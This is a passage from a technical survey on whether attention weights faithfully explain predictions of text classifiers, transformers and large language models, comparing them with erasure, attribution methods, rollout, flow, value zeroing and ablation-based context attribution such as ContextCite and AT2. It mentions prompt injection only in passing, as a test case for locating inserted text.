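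*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows how much this matters. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. Soft sufficiency measures how much closer the output stays to the original than it would with a blank input, so higher is better.

| | Tokens kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
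| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM (the paper's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except the paper's own, because they kept the most text. The paper corrects for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that their average equals a fixed value, then repeating the test for values from 0.05 to 0.95. After this correction, random scores came last on film reviews for both Llama and a second model, Mistral. The flaw in the original metric had also put attention below integrated gradients. With the correction, attention did better in both models, scoring 0.603 against 0.585 in one and 0.495 against 0.463 in the other.

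Attention still didn't do well on every measure after the correction. Averaged over five datasets, attention's soft comprehensiveness was about the same as that of random scores (0.768 against 0.779 in one model, 0.507 against 0.499 in the other). The paper also acknowledges that zeroing token vectors can still produce inputs unlike natural text. The bias does not affect leave-one-out, which always removes one word, or tests that remove the same number of words for each method.

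### Disagreement among importance measures

If attention should agree with established importance measures, those measures should presumably agree with one another. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do, using a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They compared five methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on the text with those on a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values, using integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. For DistilBERT, they measured attention with rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers into one score per token.

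The table gives the average Kendall's tau for some of the pairs, computed on 500 test texts for each of three trained models.

| | SST-2: BiLSTM | SST-2: DistilBERT | IMDB: BiLSTM | IMDB: DistilBERT | SNLI: BiLSTM | SNLI: DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
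| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

On the BiLSTM's sentiment tasks, the other methods largely agree with each other but not with attention, as Jain and Wallace had found with gradients and leave-one-out. On DistilBERT, nearly all the methods disagree with each other. Even the two approximations of Shapley values produce almost unrelated rankings. Attention's tau with the five methods on DistilBERT ranges from 0.05 to 0.27 across all five datasets.

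*Order in the Court*, an earlier version of the study, reports average tau values that leave out comparisons between a method and the SHAP variant based on it. On the BiLSTM, the methods have an average tau of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention. On DistilBERT, the figures are 0.11 and 0.17, so attention agrees with the other methods slightly better than they agree with one another. Anyone who rejects attention on DistilBERT because of its low agreement would have to reject the other methods too.

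Some of this disagreement may come from the statistic, since tau gives as much weight to the order of unimportant words as to the order of important ones. For one SST-2 sentence, the heatmaps look alike, and almost all the methods highlight "technically", but the average tau is 0.01. In another example, from a dataset of sentence pairs, the methods do highlight different words. Neely and colleagues found similar results with Spearman and Pearson correlations. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared only the top-ranked features and still found widespread disagreement.

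Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods. Without an independent standard, a rank correlation measures only how similar two rankings are. They also question the assumption that a prediction has one ideal ranking of words. For example, if two words contradict each other, there may be no right answer about which matters more.

The conclusion is reasonable, but it is a weak defense of attention. When two references disagree, no ranking can match both. If there are no ties, the share of word pairs that the references order differently cannot exceed the sum of the shares that attention orders differently from each. Attention's average tau with the two references can therefore be at most (1 + tau between the references)/2. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, with DistilBERT on SST-2, this limit is 0.52. Attention's average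 tau with them is 0.09, so their disagreement with each other explains only part of attention's low agreement.

The study also provides little evidence about erasure itself, because leave-one-out was not among the five methods. LIME comes closest, because it also masks words. Low agreement between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT means that researchers cannot assume that one of these methods can stand in for another, as they often do when erasure is too slow. It does not show that leave-one-out scores mismeasure the effect of removing a word.

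The 2021 version of the study recommends diagnostic tests of an explanation's quality as an alternative to measuring agreement. The 2022 version suggests combining such tests with people's judgments of whether explanations match their intuition for the task. Those judgments can establish only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful, which is what agreement was meant to assess.

Agreement also depends on the model's training. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained models on tabular data, not text, and added a term to the loss that rewards agreement between plain gradients and integrated gradients. On a housing dataset, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For LIME and SmoothGrad, another gradient method, it rose from 56% to 79%, although neither was part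 of the loss. In one comparison, on electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

They chose this pair of methods partly because agreement between them may push the network towards a linear function. In a linear model, each feature contributes a fixed amount, and many importance measures give the same result. High agreement may therefore show that a model is simple near a given input, not that any of the methods is especially good. Similarly, a higher correlation between attention and gradients after a change in training, such as Mohankumar and colleagues reported, is not by itself evidence that attention has become more faithful.

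### Using attribution methods instead of attention

Bastings and Filippova argue that much of the debate about attention is unnecessary. They think most researchers in it want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers designed attribution methods (Bastings and Filippova's "saliency methods") to answer this question. These methods typically follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point along the way. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

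Convenience is also a weak reason to prefer attention, because attention weights require one forward pass through the network and a gradient requires only an additional backward pass. Bastings and Filippova still think attention can be useful for other goals and users. They cite a study in which attention trained with human guidance helped people finish a task faster.

Neely and colleagues' results weaken one part of this argument. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both follow the whole computation, yet on DistilBERT their rankings of the words in an SST-2 sentence are almost unrelated, so following the whole computation does not guarantee a definite answer. Bastings and Filippova deliberately endorse no particular method, so a developer who accepts their advice still has to choose one, and the choice may determine which words rank highest.

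The methods may disagree partly because they measure different things. Bastings and Filippova distinguish *sensitivity*, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, from *saliency*, how much a word contributes to this prediction. Plain gradients measure sensitivity, while integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the word's vector measure saliency. A model can be very sensitive to a position even if the word there contributes little.

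These problems weaken Bastings and Filippova's case for attribution methods in general more than their case against attention. The case against attention rests on information that attention weights leave out, and that information is still missing even if other measures disagree with each other. Leave-one-out directly shows a developer what happens when a particular word is missing, as long as the shortened text is not too strange. It is less useful for explaining how several words together produced a prediction. Bastings and Filippova concede that this limit applies to every method that assigns one score to each word.

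## Transformer encoders: attention combined across layers

A BiLSTM classifier with one attention layer gives each word a single attention weight, which researchers can compare directly with the effect of erasing that word. A transformer encoder such as BERT produces many weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes a separate set of weights over all positions for each position in the text. For a text of 122 tokens, that makes more than two million weights. Researchers have to reduce these to one score per token before they can compare attention with erasure, and the result depends heavily on how they do it.

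### Inside a transformer layer

Each head turns the vector x_j at every position into a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine α_ij, the weight that position i puts on position j, and the head averages the value vectors using these weights. The layer combines the heads' averages and adds the result to the original vector x_i (a residual connection). Layer normalisation then rescales the sum, and a feed-forward network transforms each position separately, with its own residual connection and normalisation.

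A classifier usually computes its prediction from the last layer's vector at a special classification token. This token's attention weights in that layer resemble those in a BiLSTM classifier, but they don't show the information the token collected in all the earlier layers and carried forward through the residual connections. By the last layer, each position it attends to also already contains a mixture of tokens.

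### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace attention back to the input tokens. They average the weights of a layer's heads into a matrix W, in which row i holds the weights that position i assigns. To represent the residual connection, they mix W equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for each position keeping its own vector:

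A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I.

*Attention rollout* multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first. Each entry in the result is a sum over all paths from a final-layer position to an input token, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

Suppose an encoder with two layers and one head reads "dull film" and takes its prediction from the second position.

| | Attention to "dull" | Attention to "film" | With residual, "dull" | With residual, "film" |
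|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position "dull" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Layer 1, position "film" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Layer 2, position "film" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The rollout score of "dull" is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.54, and that of "film" is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.46. The last layer's attention ranks "film" first, but rollout ranks "dull" first, because layer 1 had already mixed much of "dull" into the vector at "film".

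Rollout would correctly trace the sources of the final vector if each layer only averaged vectors and added the old one back with equal weight. Even then, its scores would correspond to the weights α_t in the one-layer classifier, while the erasure effect also depends on how far each word's push is from the average. *AtMan* (2023) points out that rollout ignores the model's output distribution, so a token gets the same score for every class.

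### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, *attention flow*, treats the weights in A as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the final position, and each path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, "dull" gets 0.20 through one path and 0.45 through the other, for a total of 0.65. "Film" gets 0.10 and 0.55, which is also 0.65. Each token's score is calculated separately, so the scores need not sum to 1. The tie fits Abnar and Zuidema's description of flow as tending to spread importance over the most attended tokens, while rollout separates them more sharply.

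Flow is also slow to compute. The published bound on its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout.

### Correlation with blank-out scores

Abnar and Zuidema compared both methods with *blank-out*, which replaces one token at a time with an unknown-word token and measures the change in the probability of the correct class. They trained a small six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because "key" is singular. The model was 96% accurate. The table gives the average Spearman correlation (a rank correlation that, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1) between blank-out scores and the classification token's attention in each layer, for 2,000 test texts.

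| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods agree with erasure far better than raw attention does. But raw attention in the first layer, where each vector still represents only one token, does almost as well as either method.

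The first column also shows that a single token can change these correlations substantially. In layer 1, rollout halves every weight and then adds 0.5 to the classification token's weight on itself. The order of the other tokens stays the same, so the fall from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from the rank of that one token. One token can have this much effect because the text is short. If two rankings of 15 tokens are identical, moving one token from last place to first in one of them lowers their Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.63.

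Abnar and Zuidema also tested a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, but compared attention only with gradients. In the last layer, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Neely and colleagues later also found low agreement on DistilBERT between rollout and five other importance measures.

### Whether attention flow gives Shapley values

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) give a theoretical reason to prefer attention flow. They ask which scores could be Shapley values in a game where the tokens are the players and each group of tokens has a payoff. The payoff does not have to be the model's output.

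They claim to prove that attention weights cannot be Shapley values if some tokens receive more attention than others, and that the same holds for rollout. They also argue that leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values, except in degenerate cases. Attention flows can be Shapley values if all the players come from the same layer, a group's payoff is the total flow that passes through it, and the flow is calculated only once, on the whole network.

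Their proof for flow relies on the claim that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In "dull film", for example, either token can carry 0.65 alone, but together they carry only 1, because the pipes at the final position have a total capacity of 1. "Film" therefore adds 0.65 when "dull" is absent and 0.35 when it is present. The two tokens have identical roles in this game, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. A single calculation of the maximum flow could instead give "dull" anything from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the algorithm.

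The theorem holds if a group's payoff is the sum of its tokens' flows in that one calculation. Each token then always adds its own flow to the payoff, so that flow is its Shapley value. But any list of numbers, including attention weights and rollout scores, can be made into Shapley values this way. The rollout scores of 0.54 and 0.46 are also one of the possible maximum flows. Metzger and colleagues calculate a separate flow for each token, define a group's payoff as the sum of its tokens' flows, and call the resulting link to Shapley values trivial.

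The claim about leave-one-out is also too strong. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky split the Shapley value into the leave-one-out score divided by the number of players, n, and a remainder. They conclude that the two measures must differ whenever the remainder is not zero. But if the players' contributions add up, the remainder is (n − 1)/n times the leave-one-out score, and the two measures are equal. The measures can differ when words interact, for example when two adjectives can replace each other.

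The choice of payoff matters more than these details when comparing attention flow with erasure. The total flow from a single final position is always 1, whatever the text or the model's prediction, so it doesn't reflect the model's confidence, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say it does. A Shapley value for attention flow therefore doesn't indicate how the prediction would change if a word were removed. Unsurprisingly, Neely and colleagues found an average tau of only 0.17 between attention flow and two approximations of Shapley values for the model's output.

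### Weighting attention by vector length

Rollout and flow both use the attention weights without accounting for the vectors they multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that a head's output at position i is a sum of terms α_ij f(x_j), where α_ij is the attention weight and f(x_j) is the vector at position j after the head has transformed it. They measure each token's contribution by the length of its term, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3, less than the 0.5 contributed by a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5.

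Vector length helps explain why BERT's large attention weights on the token that separates two text segments have so little influence on its output. On 992 Wikipedia texts, Kobayashi and colleagues found that this token's transformed vectors were short, and that they tended to be shortest where its weight was largest (a Spearman correlation of −0.69). BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words through vector length rather than attention. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while a word's attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06).

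The method applies to transformers the same idea as using α_t v_t instead of α_t, but it measures only the length of each vector and ignores its direction. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions therefore both count as large contributions, although they cancel in the sum. Kobayashi and colleagues did not compare their scores with erasure, but they showed that the scores recover word alignments in a German-to-English translation model better than attention weights do, with an error rate of 25.0% instead of 29.8% in the best layer.

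A follow-up paper, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021), measured how much each attention block takes from other tokens and how much it keeps from the token's own vector. By vector length, other tokens supplied an average of 19% in BERT-base and 16% in RoBERTa-base, whereas rollout's equal mixing implies almost 50%. Rollout's error compounds with depth. If each layer keeps half of a token's vector, the direct path through 12 layers preserves 0.02% of it, but if each layer keeps 81%, the path preserves 8%. These figures are rough because lengths are not true proportions, but they suggest that rollout mixes tokens far too quickly in BERT.

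### Value zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, bring erasure inside the network. To find out how much position i depends on token j in a given layer, they take three steps:

1. Set token j's value vector to zero in every head of that layer, leaving all queries and keys as they were.
2. Run the rest of the layer, including the residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward network.
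3. Measure the cosine distance between the new output vector at position i and the original one.

Value zeroing sets a token's value vector to zero but leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same. Deleting the token from the layer's input would change them. Zeroing the value vector has the same effect as setting its attention weight to zero, so value zeroing amounts to Serrano and Smith's weight erasure, except that it doesn't rescale the remaining weights.

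Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on sentences in which a single word determines the correct form of another, such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne." They masked "do" and had BERT choose between "do" and "does". They then combined each type of score across layers with rollout and calculated the result's Spearman correlation with blank-out scores.

| | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
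|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Attention weighted by vector length | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The same, with residual connection and normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Rollout of ordinary attention weights does no better than chance here, although its correlation reached 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's small model. The two tasks are very similar, since both depend mainly on grammatical number, but the models differ. Abnar and Zuidema's model was trained only on verb number, whereas this one is pretrained and has twice as many layers. The high correlation may therefore be specific to the small model.

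Weighting by vector length helps, but also accounting for the residual connection and normalisation removes the gain. Mohebbi and colleagues attribute this to the feed-forward network, which those scores leave out. They also argue that the 2021 study understated mixing, because the vector a residual connection carries forward already contains context from earlier layers.

A method can find the decisive word in every one of these sentences and still correlate only weakly with blank-out, which may explain why even the best correlation looks low. If a method always ranks the decisive word first, as blank-out does, and orders the rest at random, the expected Spearman correlation is 3/(n + 1) for n tokens, or 0.25 for 11 tokens. So value zeroing could have found the decisive word every time and still had about the same correlation. In a separate test that compared each layer's scores directly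 with the position of that word, value zeroing did better than the other attention-based methods, while raw attention did worse than random scores.

Value zeroing is a form of erasure, so its lead shows that removing a token's contribution within each layer partly predicts the effect of removing the token from the input. It does not show that attention weights reliably measure a token's importance.

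### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Rollout remains in common use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists it as one of two standard methods for transformers. The other is relevance propagation, which distributes a class's score backwards through both the attention and feed-forward layers.

On text classifiers, the poor results for attention alone have mostly held up. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, compared a dozen methods on BERT-base, using film, Yelp and Amazon reviews. They removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens in order of importance and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. The three best methods all used the network's activations (its internal vectors) and ranked above raw attention and rollout.

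The best-performing method, which Han and colleagues proposed, multiplies three quantities for each token and layer: the average attention the token receives, the gradient, and the difference between the token's vector and a vector from a text that the model assigns to another class. Attention is therefore useful as one factor in a product, as it was in Serrano and Smith's experiments. The size of the method's lead is less informative, because Han and colleagues build each explanation only from candidates that do well on a deletion test and then judge it by a very similar test.

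Rollout may be weak partly because it hardly responds to the text. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows rollout scores for two texts in six models, including BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The scores concentrate on a few unimportant tokens and look much the same for both texts. This is only a visual comparison, but it fits the near-zero correlations that Mohebbi and colleagues found.

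Training can make the most attended tokens matter more. In *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025), masking the three tokens with the most attention reduced a measure of semantic similarity by 12.5% on AG News and 14.0% on IMDB. After training that adjusted attention based on the output's sensitivity, the reductions were 27.0% and 25.5%. Since the training changes more than the attention, the reductions may be larger partly because the new model depends on fewer words.

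Rollout's best recent result comes from image classifiers, but its scores differed too much between datasets to generalise from. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) removes patches from a small vision transformer's input in order of importance and scores how much confidence remains, so lower is better. On one dataset, rollout scored 0.22, against 0.48 for a random order, and beat the last layer's attention. On MVTec, a second dataset, rollout again beat the last layer's attention, but its score was worse, at 0.77, and RISE, which masks random parts of the image, outperformed both. The paper suggests that on MVTec the attention patterns from pretraining only partly match what the fine-tuned classifier uses to decide.

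## Large language models: attention and the effect of removing context

When a large language model answers a question from a document, the document may contain thousands of words, so deleting each one in turn would be slow. The model also generates text, one token at a time, instead of a probability for each of a few classes. Researchers therefore usually remove (*ablate*) sentences, passages or documents and measure how much less probable the model's original response becomes. Several studies have tested whether attention weights can predict these effects without rerunning the model for each removal.

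### Scoring a fixed response

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) split the context C into parts called sources, usually sentences. Given a question Q, the log-probability of a response R with tokens r_1 to r_n is

log p(R | C, Q) = Σ_i log p(r_i | C, Q, r_1, …, r_(i−1)).

After removing a source, they feed the same response back to the model and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens again. Each ablation takes one forward pass because the model doesn't write a new response. To explain a single statement, they sum over only that statement's tokens and leave the earlier part of the response in place.

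Suppose a model answers "21 yards", with a probability of 0.6 for "21" and 0.9 for "yards" after it. If removing a sentence from the context lowers the probability of "21" to 0.05 and leaves that of "yards" unchanged, the log-probability of the response falls by ln(0.6/0.05) = 2.48, all of it from "21".

A source can cause a statement without supporting it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, removing that sentence should make the wrong answer less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which looks for the sources that cause a model to generate a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support the statement, as a citation in an article does. The two can give different results, as faithfulness and plausibility can, and ablation measures only contribution.

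Two scores measure how well a method predicts ablation effects. The *top-k drop* is the fall in log-probability after removing the k sources that the method ranks highest. To compute the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), researchers draw random sets of sources to keep, predict the result for each set by adding the scores of its sources, and calculate the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the response's actual probabilities. LDS is a broader test than a rank correlation with leave-one-out scores because it includes contexts with many sources missing.

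### ContextCite

The method that gives *ContextCite* its name estimates the scores in three steps:

1. Keep each source with probability ½, delete the others, and record the log-odds of the response, ln(p/(1 − p)).
2. Repeat this for 32 to 256 random selections.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present, with a penalty (LASSO) that sets many coefficients to zero. The coefficients are the scores.

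In one example, 32 forward passes were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out needs one pass per sentence. A small number of passes can be enough because most statements depend on only a few sentences.

Random ablations also reduce the redundancy problem. If two sentences contain the same fact and either is enough for the response, both leave-one-out scores are zero. An ordinary linear fit to the four combinations of keeping or removing them instead gives each sentence half of their joint effect. Like Shapley values, these scores show that both sentences matter, but they don't show that either one alone is enough.

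Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using questions about Wikipedia articles (TyDi QA), questions that require several documents (HotpotQA) and news summaries (CNN DailyMail). With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, gradients, semantic similarity, and attention averaged over all heads and layers. Leave-one-out is by definition optimal at finding the single most important source, because it removes each source in turn, so ContextCite could at best match it on that task.

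The attention baseline came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The Llama result is better than most earlier findings on text classifiers would suggest. However, a user can't tell in advance whether attention will work well on a new model, and checking requires the ablations that attention was supposed to replace.

Another experiment offers some evidence that ablation is a sound reference here. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted hidden instructions into the context (a prompt injection attack), so they knew without relying on ablation what had caused the model's unwanted response. ContextCite ranked the inserted text first in more than 95% of cases. This is an easy test, however, because a successful attack gives the response one dominant cause.

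Deleting whole sentences from a document also raises less concern than deleting words from a sentence, because the remaining sentences stay grammatical even when half are removed. A pronoun may still lose the name it refers to, so the score partly reflects how the language model handles such gaps.

### Divergence instead of log-probability

*Attributing Response to Context* (2025) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) to identify the context a response relies on in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up documents and gives them to the model with the question. Its method, ARC-JSD, requires no fine-tuning, gradients or linear model fitted to ablations. The paper presents this as an advantage over approaches that need hundreds of ablations per response, though ContextCite often needed only 32. It also combines JSD with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate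 vectors into predictions, to locate the attention heads and feed-forward layers involved in using the context.

JSD and the fall in log-probability can rank the same ablations differently. The fall in log-probability depends only on the token in the response, while JSD compares the probabilities of every possible next token and has an upper limit. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the one in the response has a probability of 0.9. If removing one sentence lowers this to 0.09 and removing another lowers it to 0.0009, the falls in log-probability are 2.3 and 6.9, but the JSDs are 0.38 and 0.52. One token that becomes nearly impossible can therefore account for much of the fall in a response's total log-probability, whereas moderate changes at many tokens have more influence on a sum of JSDs.

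Since JSD has no sign, a high score alone does not show that a sentence made the response more likely.

### Learning which attention heads to use

Averaging attention across heads treats every head as equally informative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows why this may fail, using an example in which Phi-3.5-mini had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football report. One head in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25", the distances of his three field goals, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report. The token with the highest average attention seemed arbitrary.

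Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θ for each head. The score of source s is

score(s) = Σ_(l,h) θ_(l,h) · a_(l,h)(s),

where a_(l,h)(s) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. Training chooses the coefficients so that the scores predict the effects of random ablations as closely as possible. The coefficients then stay the same for every new text.

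Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which takes about 64,000 forward passes. Once trained, AT2 scores a response in less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the attention weights have to be recomputed. Fitting a separate linear model to each response takes at least 32 passes for similar quality, so AT2 starts to save computation overall after roughly 2,000 responses. It saves none for someone explaining a few responses from a model without trained coefficients.

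They compared AT2 with average attention, gradients and separate linear models based on 32 to 256 ablations. The tests covered two kinds of task:

| | Finding the context behind a response | Finding the thoughts behind a response |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B |
| Test datasets | CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO | DROP, Global Opinions QA |
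| General training data | Dolly 15k | AGIEval |
| Erased units | Tokens or sentences | Tokens or sentences |

The "thoughts" are the text a reasoning model writes before its final response. The questions in DROP require reasoning about a passage, and those in Global Opinions QA ask for opinions on world issues.

AT2 outperformed average attention and gradients on both kinds of task, and did about as well as separate linear models that used a substantial number of ablations. The advantage of learned coefficients over an average was clearest on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite badly. Coefficients trained on the general datasets worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and those trained with single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

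This success does not show that raw attention weights are faithful. AT2 uses only the weights, so each coefficient has to account for everything the model does with the vectors that a head collects. A fixed coefficient can do this if the head has a similar role in every text, such as copying facts from the context into the response. It will work less well if the same head makes the response more likely in one text and less likely in another.

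A head can also receive a large coefficient without passing on the information itself, because training favors any head whose attention correlates with ablation effects. Such a head may only attend to the same places as an influential one. Removing individual heads would help distinguish these cases.

AT2 is trained on ablations and mostly evaluated with them, which favours it over attention and gradients. In an experiment that used a different standard, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave the models HotpotQA questions with many irrelevant passages, kept only the highest-scoring passages, and had the models answer again. Selecting passages with AT2 improved the answers more than using average attention or a separate linear model based on 32 ablations. The scores were thus useful for something other than predicting probabilities, though passages that help a model answer correctly need not be the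 ones that caused its first answer.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention from individual heads to predict the effect of removing image regions. For a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer, each region has 1,152 attention values. The estimator is trained only on cases where the model's final answer was right, so it may be less reliable for wrong answers, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

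### Influence through generated text

Keeping the response fixed can hide part of a source's influence. In the football example, the model first gives the shortest distance, 21 yards, and then lists all three field goals, including the 21-yard one. It can copy the second "21" from the first sentence of its response, so removing the sentence about that field goal from the report may barely affect the second mention, even though the number originally came from the report.

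*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses the same problem in methods that score each generated token separately. These methods add up each prompt token's direct influence on the generated tokens but ignore the influence of earlier generated tokens on later ones. The paper's method, CAGE, includes this influence. It sets negative scores to zero, rescales the scores for each generated token to sum to 1, and follows every path back to the prompt.

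Suppose the prompt has two tokens, A and B, and the model generates C and then D. C depends 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, while D depends 0.1 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.6 on C. Counting only direct influence, B is three times as important to D as A is. Including the paths through C gives A a score of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and B a score of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, so A is now more important than B. If M is the matrix of direct scores, the total scores are M(I − M)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. This resembles attention rollout, but it multiplies scores along the sequence of generated tokens instead of through the layers.

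CAGE raised faithfulness scores by an average of up to 40%, and by 134% in the best case, across Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Walker and Ewetz used datasets that require multi-step reasoning, where influence through earlier text should be strongest. CAGE cannot show that a prompt token opposed the response, because it discards negative scores.

If a reasoning model has already written down a fact from the prompt in its chain of thought, both its attention weights and the ablation effects may point to the chain of thought. The two measures can then agree perfectly and still miss the part of the prompt that the fact came from.

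### From sentences to single words

Users often can't inspect a commercial model's attention or run their own ablations inside it, so they may want to study an open model instead. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model's measurements carry over to another. They used eleven models, five of them open, from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. In the main experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and the researchers scored each deletion by the resulting change in the log-odds of "true" against "false".

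They deleted one sentence at a time from the instructions, the passage and the question. For each pair of models, they then computed r², the squared Pearson correlation between the two models' scores for the same deletions across all prompts. An r² of 1 means that one model's scores are an exact linear function of the other's. A second experiment repeated this for 10,000 single words. The table gives the median r² over pairs of models.

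| Measurement compared between two models | Pairs | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores, all models | 55 | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Leave-one-out scores, open models | 10 | 0.399 | 0.165 |
| Attention, average over heads and layers | 10 | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Attention rollout | 10 | 0.861 | 0.816 |
| Attention, maximum over heads and layers | 10 | 0.859 | 0.602 |

Agreement between models on leave-one-out scores falls by more than half. Their agreement on attention falls only slightly for the average and for rollout, but considerably for the maximum. None of these figures measures how well attention agrees with leave-one-out.

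The fall in leave-one-out agreement is just as large among the open models, which gave identical results every time, so run-to-run noise doesn't explain it. Chlenski and colleagues attribute the fall to the direction in which a deletion moves the model's final vector. Only movement along the line between "true" and "false" affects the answer, and agreement on how closely the movement follows this line fell from 0.201 for sentences to 0.019 for words. Agreement on the size of the movement fell proportionally less, from 0.843 to 0.538.

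Single-word erasure therefore seems to reveal more about how one model reacts to slightly damaged text than about the evidence every competent reader would use. This does not make the scores wrong, since a faithful explanation should describe the model being explained. But it is a reason to prefer erasing whole sentences when the purpose is to find the evidence behind an answer.

Attention's stability is not evidence of faithfulness either, because two models may attend to similar places in response to the prompt's layout, regardless of which evidence they use. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether an open model's attention predicts another model's leave-one-out scores, and found a median r² of no more than 0.005 for sentences.

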